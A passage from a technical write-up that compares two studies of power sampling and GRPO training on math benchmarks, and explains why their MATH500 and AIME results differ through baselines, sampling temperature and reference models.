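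The pass@k pattern appeared again in these experiments. At k = 256, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems before training and 61.4% after it. Combining the two models solved 67.5%, so the trained model's choices are useful even without the loss of variety that came with training. The combination's lead over the reference model could be due to chance, and the combination has to run both models for every token.

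### Whether the results conflict

The two studies' MATH500 results conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because the baselines differ. Karan and Du measured improvement over sampling at temperature 1, while Zhang and colleagues measured it over temperature 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution somewhat. Power sampling beat low-temperature sampling by 3.0 to 7.8 points in the first study and beat sampling at 0.6 by 2.4 to 3.5 points in the second.

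The trained models differ more. GRPO led power sampling by less than 4 points on Karan and Du's two Qwen models, and by about 10 points on all three of Zhang and colleagues' models. Karan and Du's GRPO training may have been weak, in which case power sampling matched that training but not the best that reinforcement learning can achieve. The two studies also used different reference models, so we can't tell whether the training or the reference models explain the different gaps. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Zhang and colleagues' recipe would test this directly.

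Karan and Du didn't test AIME, so the results don't conflict on harder problems. A model that solves 10% of problems puts most of its probability on wrong answers, and sharpening without a reward can easily make those answers more likely. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model solved 31% of the AIME problems within 16 attempts, while the trained model solved 20% with one, so the untrained model can do better if it gets 16 attempts and a program checks the answers.
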